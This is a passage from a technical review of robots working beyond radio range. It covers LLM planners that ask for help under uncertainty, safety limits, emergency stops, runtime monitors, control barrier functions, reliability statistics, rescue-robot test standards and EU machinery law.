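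A robot can run a small model on board and use a large one remotely, a compromise that *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno, 2026) describes as an emerging trend. When the link fails, the robot still has a planner, but perhaps a much weaker one. In *IndoorR2X* (2026), a team of robots succeeded in 92% of tests with GPT-4.1 as the planner and in 64% with a 27-billion-parameter model. A rescue team buying such a robot should ask how it performs with the remote model switched off.

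### Asking for help when uncertain

An LLM can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so a robot needs a way to detect when its plan may be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called KnowNo. The LLM proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the program reads the probability the LLM gives to each option's letter.

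These probabilities are often too high or too low, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. For each example, the program calculates

κ = 1 − (the LLM's confidence in the correct option).

With N examples and an acceptable error rate ε, it sorts the κ values from lowest to highest and sets q to the value whose position is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. In a new situation, it keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

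Suppose there are 99 examples and ε is 15%. The program takes the 85th value, say 0.75, and keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.25. At a junction, the LLM gives 0.48 to the door on the left, 0.33 to the stairs and less than 0.25 to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks. If a sign on the door raised the LLM's confidence in that option to 0.90, the robot would go through without asking.

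The method works because a new situation of the same kind as the examples is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. As a result, the options kept include the correct one at least 85% of the time, even if the LLM's confidence is badly calibrated. With a poor LLM, the robot keeps more options and asks more questions, but the 85% guarantee still holds.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the LLM knew. They set a target success rate of 75%, and the arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. When it always took the most confident option without asking, it succeeded in 38%.

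### When nobody can answer

Without a link to its operator, a robot that waited for each answer would have stalled in 92% of those trials, and one that guessed would have succeeded about half as often. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot should need to ask fewer questions on a clearly worded rescue mission. But the guarantee also holds only if new situations resemble the examples, the text describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Examples from an intact training building would not support an 85% guarantee in a collapsed one.

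A robot that can't recognise its own failure can't ask for help with it, as *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) points out. In *From Language to Action*, models sometimes treated a failed recovery as a success and carried on.

Other systems are designed to wait for the operator's answer. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), the LLM can retry a failed action or call the operator. If it calls, planning stops until the operator has done the job by teleoperation and reported back. A rescue robot built this way would need a timeout that returns control to its fallback behaviour.

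A second LLM can substitute for the person. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, uses one to narrow down the options, and a person chooses only if more than one is left. For example, if the first model's set contains the door and the stairs, and the second's contains the door and the way back, only the door remains. Keeping only the options in both sets can exclude the correct one more often. If each set contains the correct option 85% of the time and the models' errors are independent, both sets contain it only 72% of the time. To keep the original guarantee, each set has to meet a stricter target, which leaves more options in it. The two models may also make the same mistake, and the robot needs enough memory and time to run both.

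The robot can also go and look. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a planner that weighs asking a question against checking in person. In its example, a robot has to bring medicine to an injured person and doesn't know whether fire, smoke or a net blocks the possible routes. It asks about the fire and smoke first and leaves the net for later, because it probably won't need that information. After the link is lost, asking a question requires driving to a signal and back. If that takes six minutes and checking the smoky passage takes one, checking is the better choice, unless the passage could destroy the robot and the findings it hasn't reported.

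Another robot within radio range may have the information a robot needs. The simulated robots in *HEROIC* (2026) send each other route requests and directions in plain language, with a tag at the start so that simpler software can also process them. Asking another robot is most useful when that robot has already driven the route, but it can't settle what the operator meant by an instruction.

If none of these is possible, the robot can still use the options that KnowNo keeps, starting with the one that is easiest to undo, such as looking through the door on the left before climbing the stairs. If every option is hard to undo, it should choose none and follow its fallback behaviour.

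Operators can also answer some questions in advance. While the robot still has a link, its software could work through the mission on whatever map exists, find the points where more than one option remains, and ask the operator to choose. For example, it could ask whether "the stairwell" means the north one or the south one. It can't foresee what lies in places nobody has seen.

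## Safety limits that hold without an operator

Operators can make some decisions before a robot loses contact, but they can't foresee every plan its software will produce. They can rule out the most dangerous plans by setting limits that apply wherever the robot goes. While the link works, an operator who sees the robot moving toward a casualty can also stop it manually. Once the link is lost, the limits have to work without that help.

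### Goals, preferences and limits

A goal is what the robot is trying to achieve, such as searching the second floor. A preference favors one way of achieving the goal over another, such as staying off wet ground. The robot can trade preferences against each other and against the goal, so it may cross a puddle to avoid a long detour. A limit is a condition the robot may not break however much it would gain, such as never driving within 2 m of a casualty.

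Planners often add everything up in one score, but a safety limit included as a penalty can be outweighed. Suppose each find adds 10 points and driving within 2 m of a casualty subtracts 100. The robot would keep its distance if it expected one find, but it would drive right past the casualty's head to reach a room where it expected eleven. A penalty of 1,000 would only increase the number of finds needed to outweigh it. A planner that treats the distance as a limit first discards every route that breaks it, then scores the rest. If no route is left, the robot goes into a safe state.

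By this definition, the level of caution in CoSTAR's STEP planner is a preference, because the software relaxes it when the robot is trapped. Relaxing it is sensible when only the robot is at risk, but would be much harder to justify if the same setting controlled how close the robot could drive to people.

### Area, speed, distance and force

A geofence is a boundary on the map that the robot must not cross. For the DTC finals, DARPA gave teams satellite coordinates and a maximum height for each course and required them to program a geofence from these. A robot that crossed it was out of the run immediately. Every active robot also had to report its position one to four times a second, but a drone at the speed limit of 15 m/s can travel 15 m between reports a second apart. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 22.5 m to stop. The drone's own software therefore has to start braking well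 before the boundary.

Inside a collapsed building, the robot has to place the geofence on its own map. If its position estimate could be off by 2 m, the software should draw the boundary 2 m further in.

The stand-off distance is the minimum distance a robot must keep from a person. DARPA measured it from the nearest part of the robot to the nearest part of the person's body. The last column shows the energy of the heaviest robot permitted in each class when it moves at the class's speed limit.

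| Robot | Stand-off distance | Speed limit | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, up to 200 kg | 2 m | 5 m/s | 2,500 J |
| Drone under 175 g | 1 m | 15 m/s | 20 J |
| Drone of 175–300 g | 2 m | 15 m/s | 34 J |
| Drone of 300 g to 5 kg | 6 m | 15 m/s | 560 J |
| Drone of 5–9 kg | 10 m | 15 m/s | 1,010 J |

The ground robot can have the most energy but has one of the shortest safety distances. This is reasonable because it can't fall from the air onto someone and can usually stop where it is. If a robot came too close, the first response was an emergency stop. Officials could then let the run continue, but hitting a casualty ended it.

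A fixed speed limit does not guarantee that the robot keeps its distance. Suppose a ground robot first detects a casualty at 4 m and must stay 2 m away. It takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². At a speed v, it travels 0.2v before it starts braking and v²/(2 × 3) while braking, so it needs

0.2v + v²/6 ≤ 2.

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 2.9 m/s. At DARPA's limit of 5 m/s, the robot would need 5.2 m to stop and would have to detect the casualty from 7.2 m away.

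A reaction time of 0.2 s is plausible but leaves little to spare. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a drone of 30 updates a second for object detection and 10 for the trajectory planner. One cycle of each takes about 0.13 s, which leaves 0.07 s for everything else. The permitted speed falls quickly in worse conditions:

| Conditions | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.9 m/s |
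| Loose ground reduces braking to 1 m/s² | 1.8 m/s |
| The robot takes 1 s to react | 1.6 m/s |
| Dust hides the casualty until 2.5 m | 1.2 m/s |
| All three problems together | 0.4 m/s |

A robot that has lost contact with its operator should calculate its speed limit from how far away it can currently detect people and how well it can brake. If a casualty only comes into view at 1.5 m, perhaps from behind a door, no speed is low enough, because the robot is already closer than the safety limit allows before it can react. It then needs a rule for backing away.

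Robots with arms also need a limit on force. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 50 kg tracked rescue robot with a force sensor in its wrist and a gripper that can squeeze with up to 170 N, about the weight of a 17 kg object. Software can stop the arm when the sensor measures a set force, but the force keeps rising until the arm stops. Suppose the hand moves at 0.1 m/s into a surface that pushes back with an extra 10 N for every millimetre it is pressed in. If the hand keeps that speed for 0.05 s before stopping, it moves 5 mm further and adds 50 N. A clutch that slips under high load would limit the force even if the software failed, although the arm might then be too weak to open a stiff door.

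### Actions reserved for people

Athena's arm can reach 1.54 m and operate doors and valves. A rescue team may still want to reserve some actions for people even when a robot can do them, especially cutting, lifting rubble and turning valves. These actions can injure someone the robot hasn't detected, and the robot may be unable to undo them. A slab may be holding up the roof of a void with a person inside, and a valve that stops a leak may also shut off the water to the sprinklers. An operator may not know this either, but they can ask a structural engineer or the building's staff before they decide.

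The DTC rules went further and banned nearly all physical interference. No part of a team's system could touch a casualty, clear rubble, dig or deliberately damage the course. Ground robots could drop equipment such as radio relays, but only if it stayed at least 2 m from casualties.

The most reliable way to stop a robot from cutting something is to send it in without a cutter. If the team will need the cutter later, the robot can keep it locked until the operator sends a code that is valid for one action. The operator can also authorize an action before contact ends, such as closing a particular valve before 14:30 if it is still leaking. Because the operator made that decision using only the facts they had, the permission should lapse if the robot finds something new, such as a person lying under the pipe.

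Banning certain tools isn't enough, because a robot with no arm can still dislodge a slab by driving over it. Safety limits should also forbid driving on rubble that may have a person underneath. A robot can follow this rule only if it has some evidence of where people are, and the sensors that might provide it are unreliable.

### The emergency-stop dilemma

An emergency stop lets a person halt a robot whose own limits have failed. When the robot receives no signal, it must either stop, which prevents it from working beyond radio range, or carry on where nobody can stop it by radio.

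DARPA required three tiers of emergency stop at the DTC finals:

1. Each team had its own wireless stop, which it could trigger from the base station or a portable transmitter. The team had to be able to bring every robot within range to a complete standstill within 60 seconds. If a safety officer triggered the stop, the team's supervisor had to authorise and carry out the reset.
2. DARPA operated a second wireless stop, compulsory for ground robots and optional for drones.
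3. Every robot over 10 kg had a red button that stopped it within 5 seconds. The button stayed down until someone twisted it.

These stops are too slow to enforce a stand-off distance. A ground robot moving at 0.5 m/s could travel 15 m in the 30 seconds that the first tier allows for stopping, so the robot's own software has to protect a casualty 2 m away.

The second tier does not stop a robot that is out of range. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2024) describes a 9 g receiver whose output stays low until a stop message arrives, then switches to high until someone resets it. The robot treats a low output as normal operation, so it carries on if it receives nothing. DARPA's 2019 guide of the same name describes the same design for SubT, where robots had to work out of contact. The drawback is that a receiver with a broken antenna gives the same low output as a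 working one that has received no stop message. DARPA wanted this stop mainly so that staff could safely collect the robots after a run, when they would be close enough for the signal to get through.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, by contrast, describes a stop for the Spot robot that lets the motors run only while every registered controller keeps checking in within a set time. Each check-in has to answer a new number from the robot, so an old message delivered late can't keep it running. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, for example, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about 45 cm before its motors lost power. Such a short timeout is a good safeguard for experiments, but it would strand the robot at the edge of radio range.

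Making robots stop when they lose the signal can also disable robots that are working properly. During a SubT run, a brief power cut disconnected the CTU-CRAS-NORLAB operator from most of the robots. According to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments*, the deployed system had no trouble because it ran mainly on batteries. If the robots had needed constant messages from the base, a fault in the base's power supply could have stopped most of them.

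*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before a stop command reached it. Its motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had received. The researchers' operators have to hold down a button to make the robots move, but releasing it stops a robot only if the robot detects the release. A motor controller should therefore stop the motors within a fraction of a second if the robot's own computer stops sending it commands. The robot can still work beyond radio range, because its computer can keep sending commands after the radio has lost contact.

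#### Time-limited permission

The two designs differ less than they seem to, because a robot that stops without a signal may still work alone until its timeout expires, which could be ten minutes or much longer. Boston Dynamics allows the main controller on Spot a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours.

*Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019) describes a milder limit, in which each robot returns after exploring for a set time. The operator sets that time and can change it while in contact with the robot. The out-of-contact budget of CERBERUS worked in much the same way. But a robot with faulty navigation may keep wandering when it should be returning, so it needs a second deadline at which it stops.

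Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets users combine such deadlines. In its example, Spot logs an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to return after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and switches off completely after 60. This gives Spot only 10 seconds to return, enough to travel 5 m at 0.5 m/s. A rescue team might allow 10 minutes to explore, another 10 to return and 5 in reserve before the motors stop. It should leave out the complete shutdown, because a robot that switches off its computer and radio can't send an unreported find to anyone who comes near.

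A legged robot also has to sit before its motors lose power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting power abruptly makes the robot drop. The Spot robots in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* received a command to sit first, even in an emergency stop.

| Method | Can the robot work beyond radio range? | Who can stop it there? | Main weakness |
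|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without a signal | No | Nobody needs to | A fault at the base can halt every robot |
| Stop only on a message | Yes | Nobody at the base | A broken receiver goes unnoticed |
| Time-limited permission | Until the time runs out | Nobody before the deadline | The robot may stop in a passage |
| Transmitter carried by rescuers | Yes | Rescuers nearby | They need to know the robot is there |
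| Button on the robot | Yes | Anyone who can reach it | They have to approach a moving machine |

The button is of limited use because Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, which covers the use of the company's equipment on Spot, requires everyone to stay at least 2 m from the robot, too far away to press it. The document also does not permit use where communication is poor or unknown, so a team that sent this equipment beyond radio range would be operating outside the supplier's limits.

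The best arrangement is probably time-limited permission with a second deadline, plus a stop transmitter for every rescue team that goes in. A stop message contains very little data, so it can use a lower frequency than video and may reach further around corners. DARPA's receiver works at around 900 MHz. A stop button is still useful for a robot that is stuck or moving slowly. None of these can stop a robot quickly when it is alone with a casualty, so its own software has to enforce the limits in that situation.

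### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can enforce a limit without proof that a learned walking policy or an LLM will respect it. It is a simple, checked program that watches the complex controller and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. In the usual design, known as Simplex, the process is as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as driving forward at 2 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates where this would put the robot at the next check.
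3. It works out whether a simple backup controller, which may do nothing but brake, could still keep the robot within the limit from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over until the robot has a safe margin again.

Suppose the robot in the speed example is driving at 2 m/s towards a casualty and the monitor checks every 0.1 s. The robot would travel 0.2 m before the next check, 0.4 m while reacting and 0.67 m while braking, a total of 1.27 m. The monitor lets the robot continue when it is 3.4 m from the casualty but makes it brake at 3.2 m.

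Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor and the backup work, and both can be very short programs. The monitor should run on a separate processor so it still works if the main computer crashes. The backup has to suit the robot. Braking is enough for a tracked robot on a flat floor, while a legged robot halfway up a staircase may have to take another step before it can stop safely.

### Control barrier functions

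A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it. A control barrier function lets the software change a command by as little as necessary. Engineers choose a function h that is positive while the robot is within the limit, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a stand-off distance of 2 m, the simplest choice is h = d − 2, where d is the distance to the casualty in metres. The software allows only commands for which

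dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts within the limit never crosses the boundary.

If the casualty is lying still, dh/dt is simply the robot's approach speed v with a minus sign, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 2).

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 4 m away, at 1 m/s from 3 m and at 0.5 m/s from 2.5 m. The software picks the permitted command closest to what the planner requested, so it slows only the part of the movement that brings the robot nearer. If a casualty comes into view at 1.5 m, h is −0.5 and the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s or more.

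The guarantee fails if α demands more than the brakes can deliver. A robot that always approaches at the highest permitted speed has to slow down at a rate of α²(d − 2). At 4 m, that is 2 m/s² for α = 1, which the robot in the example can manage, but 8 m/s² for α = 2, which it can't. Engineers can avoid this by including the stopping distance in the function:

h = d − 2 − 0.2v − v²/6.

At 4 m, this reaches zero at 2.9 m/s, the same speed limit as before.

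#### Why both depend on the sensors

Both methods use the distance the robot has measured. If the software places a casualty half a metre too far away, the robot stops at 1.5 m and the monitor registers no violation. If the camera misses the casualty completely, the robot has no distance to use. At the 70% detection rate in the room-search example, the robot would fail to apply the limit to 30% of casualties, even if the mathematics were perfect. The monitor should have its own sensor, because if it relies on the planner's camera, it will miss everyone the planner misses.

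Letting the robot approach unidentified objects very slowly is more practical than treating them all as people, which would stop it from driving down any corridor less than 4 m wide. At 0.3 m/s, the robot in the example can stop within 8 cm, and a 50 kg machine has about 2 J of kinetic energy, compared with 56 J at 1.5 m/s. The robot could still crush a hand under its tracks, so it also needs a contact sensor at the front and should not climb onto anything it can't identify.

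The DTC finals can't show how well such limits hold without people. The rules required teams to stop any robot that came too close to a casualty, and DARPA could step in if they didn't. Even the winning team often drove its robots by hand.

### When a limit blocks a victim's way out

Suppose a ground robot has lost contact with its operator in a corridor 1.5 m wide. Part of the ceiling has come down behind it, and the only way out is a gap in the rubble that a person could crawl through but the robot can't. An injured person starts crawling towards the gap. The robot backs away to keep its required 2 m distance from the person until it reaches the rubble. It then has no permitted movement left, so it stops there and blocks the gap.

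If the route behind it were open, the robot could drive out ahead of the person and keep its distance all the way. Officials could have halted the run in the DTC, but nobody can halt a robot that has lost contact.

It is safer for people to write an exception in advance than to let the planner weigh the limit against the person's need to escape, which would turn the limit into a preference when nobody can check the robot's judgement. The stand-off distance is mainly meant to prevent a moving robot from hitting someone, so the exception can allow a shorter distance and restrict movement much more tightly. If a person is less than 2 m away and there is no other exit on the map, the robot could creep sideways at up to 0.1 m/s, never towards the person, and stop at the slightest contact. Athena is 0.5 m wide, so a robot of that size could move against one wall and leave a metre free. It could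 then announce that it has stopped and switch off its motors.

The robot will often apply this exception wrongly. Suppose a person needs the robot to move aside in one encounter out of 200, and the software detects 90% of these cases but also falsely detects the same need in 2% of the other encounters. About four out of five uses of the exception would then be mistakes. This is acceptable if the exception only lets the robot creep away from a person, but not if it lets the robot push past or move them.

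A wider robot might have no room to move aside. It should then stop and release its tracks so that someone can push it, because an injured person has little chance of shifting a 50 kg machine with its tracks locked. Pressing the red button could make things worse if it also locks the tracks. A 200 kg robot, the heaviest the DTC allowed, would probably be too heavy to push even with its tracks released, which is a good reason not to send one into a corridor it would fill.

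## Reliability, testing and legal requirements

Limits and fallback behaviours help only while the robot is working. If it breaks down within reach of its operators, they can often repair it and carry on, but beyond radio range most breakdowns end the mission. A rescue team therefore needs to know how often its robot fails, and how far to trust that figure at a site where nobody has tested the robot.

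### How often robots fail

Reliability is the probability that a robot works without failing for a given time under given conditions. A robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) is its total operating time divided by the number of failures. Availability is the share of time the robot is fit for use, so it also depends on how long repairs take.

If failures are random, the robot is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its twentieth, and its reliability over a time t is

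R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF).

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 24 hours has an 85% chance of finishing a 4-hour mission (e^(−4/24)), but only a 37% chance of running for a full 24 hours.

The 24-hour figure comes from real robots, though old ones. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) calculated it from the failures of 15 robots over three years and found an availability of 54%. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) found an MTBF of only 8 hours and an availability below 50% for 13 robots over two years. With an MTBF of 8 hours, a robot has a 61% chance of finishing a 4-hour mission.

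For a team with a single robot, availability matters as much as reliability. Based on the 2004 figures, the robot has a 46% chance (0.54 × 0.85) of working when the call comes and then finishing a 4-hour mission. With three such robots, the chance that at least one does both is 84% if they fail independently, but robots of the same model driving through the same dust probably won't.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of ground robot, with data from the World Trade Center response, and reported a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. One military test recorded 35 failures in 32 days. Common causes included short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video, so some of these failures were lost or degraded links. A robot that could restore contact on its own might have avoided them, but the extra software could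 also have caused new faults in the control system, which was already the most common source of failures in the 2004 data.

Many of the faults were minor. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reports that in two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on site. If a team can do that during a mission, only one failure in three ends it, and a robot with a 24-hour mean time between failures (MTBF) has a 95% chance of finishing a 4-hour mission, up from 85%. The chance stays at 85% for a robot that has lost contact, unless it can recover by itself.

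All these percentages assume a constant failure rate, and Carlson and colleagues warn that the times between failures varied too widely for the averages to predict future times. If half the robots in a fleet run for an average of 4 hours before failing and the other half for 44, the fleet's average is 24 hours, but a robot picked at random has only a 64% chance of finishing a 4-hour mission.

The failure rate also changes with the ground, and *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the usual calculation to include operating conditions. As an example, take a robot with an MTBF of 40 hours on flat floors and 5 hours on rubble. If it spends three hours on floors and one on rubble, the chance of finishing is

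e^(−(3/40 + 1/5)) = 76%.

Rubble takes up a quarter of the mission but accounts for almost three-quarters of the risk. A mean time between failures (MTBF) measured in a parking lot would therefore be far too high for a collapsed building.

### Newer failure data

Ground robots have improved greatly since 2005, but recent field reports contain less data for calculating reliability. *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024) describes an ANYmal that surveyed woodland in Finland on missions of 10 to 20 minutes, walking up to 600 m. It once got stuck in damp ground that its sensors had not detected. Most of the safety operator's interventions lasted about 15 seconds, long enough to drive the robot out of a dead end that its planner could not escape. Any of these problems could have ended the mission if the robot had lost contact with its operator.

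*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) concluded after five campaigns that legged robot hardware is mature and can cope with mud, branches and undergrowth. This conclusion makes the old failure rates a poor guide to modern legged robots, but it doesn't provide a new rate.

The largest recent set of figures comes from Sentry, an autonomous research submarine. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 of its dives, covering about 5,400 hours of operation. Of these dives, 43.1% departed from the plan in some way, but only 5.4% were aborted. That is one dive with a departure for every 28 hours of operation and one aborted dive for every 225. The chance of completing a 4-hour mission without a failure is 87% if any departure from the plan counts as one, or 98% if only aborted dives do. Buyers therefore need to know which events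 a manufacturer counted as failures when it quotes a mean time between failures (MTBF).

Sentry's record shows that an autonomous robot can have frequent faults and still finish most of its missions. It can't show how often a rescue robot would finish, because Sentry works in open water, without obstacles such as staircases, and its operators sometimes stepped in. The sorting of the dive reports is also somewhat uncertain, because the two language models that did it fully agreed on only 68% of the detailed categories. The researchers settled the rest by hand.

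### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes n test runs without a failure. If its true reliability per run were R, the chance of such a record would be Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the reliability at which that chance is just 5%:

R = 0.05^(1/n).

Ten clean runs give 74%. This is a weak result for a perfect score, but a robot that fails one mission in four still has a 5.6% chance of ten clean runs in a row. Higher claims need far more testing:

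| Reliability to show | Clean runs at 80% confidence | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Hours at 95%, for 4-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 14 | 56 |
| 90% | 16 | 29 | 116 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 | 236 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 | 1,196 |

The 299 runs in the last row amount to almost 50 days of continuous driving. If the robot fails once, the total rises to 473 runs. The earlier runs may also no longer count after a significant change to the robot or its software, and research teams change their software constantly.

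The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of future missions. If a team runs its robot 299 times on one course, the robot meets the same slab, lighting and radio shadow every time. The team learns a lot about that course, but it has tested only one site, so n is 1 when it estimates the share of other sites the robot could handle. The formula then gives 5%, which means the team can be 95% confident only that the robot would cope with at least one site in twenty.

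Ten different sites would support a figure of 74% only if they were a random sample of future disasters, which nobody can draw. Organisers choose courses that are safe to run and easy to reset, and developers adjust their robots to the courses they practise on. Results vary even among prepared courses. DART, for example, dropped to fourth place on the DTC's night course.

Testing is more convincing for parts of the robot that face the same conditions everywhere. A team can learn how reliably a robot detects a lost link by switching off a transmitter hundreds of times in a car park, but it can't use the same method to learn how often the robot will get out of a collapsed hotel. Engineers also have less to establish through repeated tests if they prove that the logic of a runtime monitor is correct.

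### The NIST and ASTM tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the standards body ASTM International have developed the best-known tests for rescue robots. Each test isolates one ability, such as climbing stairs or driving at least 150 m in a figure of eight over ramps, rather than imitating a whole disaster. Much of the apparatus is plywood with a surface about as slippery as dusty concrete, so that other laboratories can reproduce it cheaply.

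NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, from around 2013, recommends choosing 20 to 30 tests that represent the intended mission. The buyer picks an apparatus clearance of 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 m to suit the site rather than the robot. According to Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, buyers have used the tests to specify more than $60 million of robots for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams.

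#### The repetition rules

The guide's tests are meant to show at least 80% reliability with 80% confidence, normally over 30 repetitions. In a first trial, a robot can pass early if it succeeds in all of the first ten repetitions. If it fails any of them, it has to do ten more and passes with no more than one failure in 20. If it has more than one, it continues to 30 repetitions and passes with no more than three failures.

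The limits are strict enough that giving the robot three chances to pass doesn't weaken the standard. A robot with a true reliability of exactly 80% has a 10.7% chance of passing after 10 repetitions. The chance of passing at 20 adds 2.9 percentage points and the chance of passing at 30 adds 5.9, for a total of 19.5%, which is just under the 20% allowed at 80% confidence.

The guide also lets developers repeat a test as often as they like and withhold unsuccessful results. Any trial after the first must run to 30 repetitions, and the same robot would pass such a trial 12.3% of the time. Over three trials, its chance of passing at least once is 38%. A published pass is therefore much weaker evidence if the buyer doesn't know how many trials came before it. The policy makes sense because developers who fear a public failure might not test at all. A buyer can still repeat the important tests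 on delivery.

If a robot gets stuck during a trial, the operator may walk up to it, move it back to the start, spend up to ten minutes on repairs with basic tools, and continue the trial. That is realistic for a bomb-disposal robot in a street, but a robot that got stuck inside a building while out of contact would be lost. On its current web pages, NIST describes a fault as any failure that stops the robot from completing ten or more repetitions in a row, and says that testers catalogue every fault. For a robot that has lost contact, that catalogue may be more informative than the pass mark.

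#### Radio, endurance and autonomy

The guide requires a person to control the robot from a station out of sight and hearing of the course. The robot stays within radio range except in the radio tests. *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities*, a listing by Belgium's standards body, NBN, summarises one of these tests, which measures radio range without a line of sight. The test method leaves the agencies involved to coordinate frequencies, so a good result doesn't show that the link would keep working among a dozen other teams' radios.

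Endurance tests take longer, and the guide lets the standards committee or the sponsor consider the time needed when setting the number of repetitions. This is sensible, since thirty full discharges of a two-hour battery would take 60 hours of driving. But a buyer may then have the least statistical evidence about the battery, on which an out-of-contact budget depends.

The guide encourages autonomy that helps the operator, such as driving back into radio range. It scores robots with such autonomy on the same tasks as any other robot, and records the share of time the operator spends interacting with them. ASTM now lists autonomy among its test suites, alongside energy and communications, but the 2020 edition of its mobility test E2826 is still for remotely operated ground robots.

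A radio-range test measures where contact ends, but a rescue team also needs to know what the robot does after that. Testers could easily build a direct test of this from the existing apparatus. They would store a find on the robot, switch off the transmitter at a point the robot's developers did not know in advance, and count a success only if the robot returned to coverage and delivered the find. According to the table above, 29 runs without a failure would support 90% reliability at 95% confidence on that course.

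### SPARC, a common robot for rescue contests

RoboCup, an international series of robot contests, has used similar tests in its rescue league for more than two decades. Many of its test lanes derive from the ASTM methods. Each team has traditionally brought its own robot, so a good result might come from better software or from better tracks on the robot.

*SPARC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), short for Standard Platform for Autonomous Rescue Competition, presented a contest in which every team uses the same robot, the Unitree A2-W. It has four legs with a wheel on each, weighs about 52 kg, carries two lidars and runs for about an hour and a half with a 25 kg load. An A2-W won RoboCup Rescue 2026 in Incheon, South Korea, against a field of 23 teams.

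The rescue league's ten lanes include gravel, pipes and pallets, doors, stairs and a maze with walls up to 2.4 m high. Organisers can tilt some lanes and narrow the passage to 90 cm. SPARC is likely to concentrate on navigation at first, because it has no standard arm. Teams will have to publish their software after each world championship, so other groups can check a winning system on the same machine.

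The organisers are still writing the rules. The current scoring plan favours autonomy but gives some points for teleoperation, so Wang and colleagues want teams to report the two separately. This is essential for judging how a robot performs without contact, because a total score might not show how often a person was driving.

In the existing contest, a team typically makes four preliminary runs in each lane. Four clean runs show only that reliability is at least 47%, at 95% confidence, so a contest ranking will be weak evidence of any one team's reliability. The shared hardware may be more useful, because twenty teams making four runs in each of ten lanes would produce 800 runs on one type of robot. If the organisers recorded every breakdown, they would have a modern counterpart to the failure studies of 2003–2005, at least for the robot's legs, motors and sensors.

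### IEEE 7009

Several of the documents that apply when a robot loses contact with its operators are about failing safely rather than finishing the mission. IEEE 7009 covers the fail-safe design of all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The engineering association IEEE approved the standard in May 2024, published it that July and lists it as active (IEEE, 2024).

StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* contains procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a system that does badly. Like most standards, it is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. A fire service could, for example, require it in a purchase contract.

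The buyer would still have to describe the situations that matter, because a certificate for stopping safely in an open room would not cover stopping in the only passage.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets legal safety requirements for most ground robots sold or put into service in the EU. CECheck's compliance guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive. According to the guide, machines lawfully on the market before then can stay on it.

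The Regulation deals with lost links directly. Under its text as of 29 May 2026, a failed or faulty wireless connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation". The same applies when a network connection drops, fluctuates or comes back. The manufacturer has to pay particular attention to several dangers:

- The machine must not start unexpectedly, which rules out acting on an old command that arrives after an outage if this sets the robot moving.
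- It must still be able to stop if someone has already given the command.
- It must not drop or throw anything it is holding, so a gripper that opens when the link fails would be a problem.
- Its protective devices must keep working or stop the machine.

Under these provisions, a manufacturer could choose whether a robot that loses contact stops, backtracks or carries on, as long as the choice does not create a hazard. But the Regulation also requires the emergency stop to work at all times and in every operating mode. A button on the robot can meet that requirement even beyond radio range, where a radio stop would not work.

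Stricter rules apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate at varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A geofence can define that space even for a robot that chooses its own route as it explores. The manufacturer must also enable the robot to record its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. After a mission without contact, this log may be the only record of what the robot did near a casualty.

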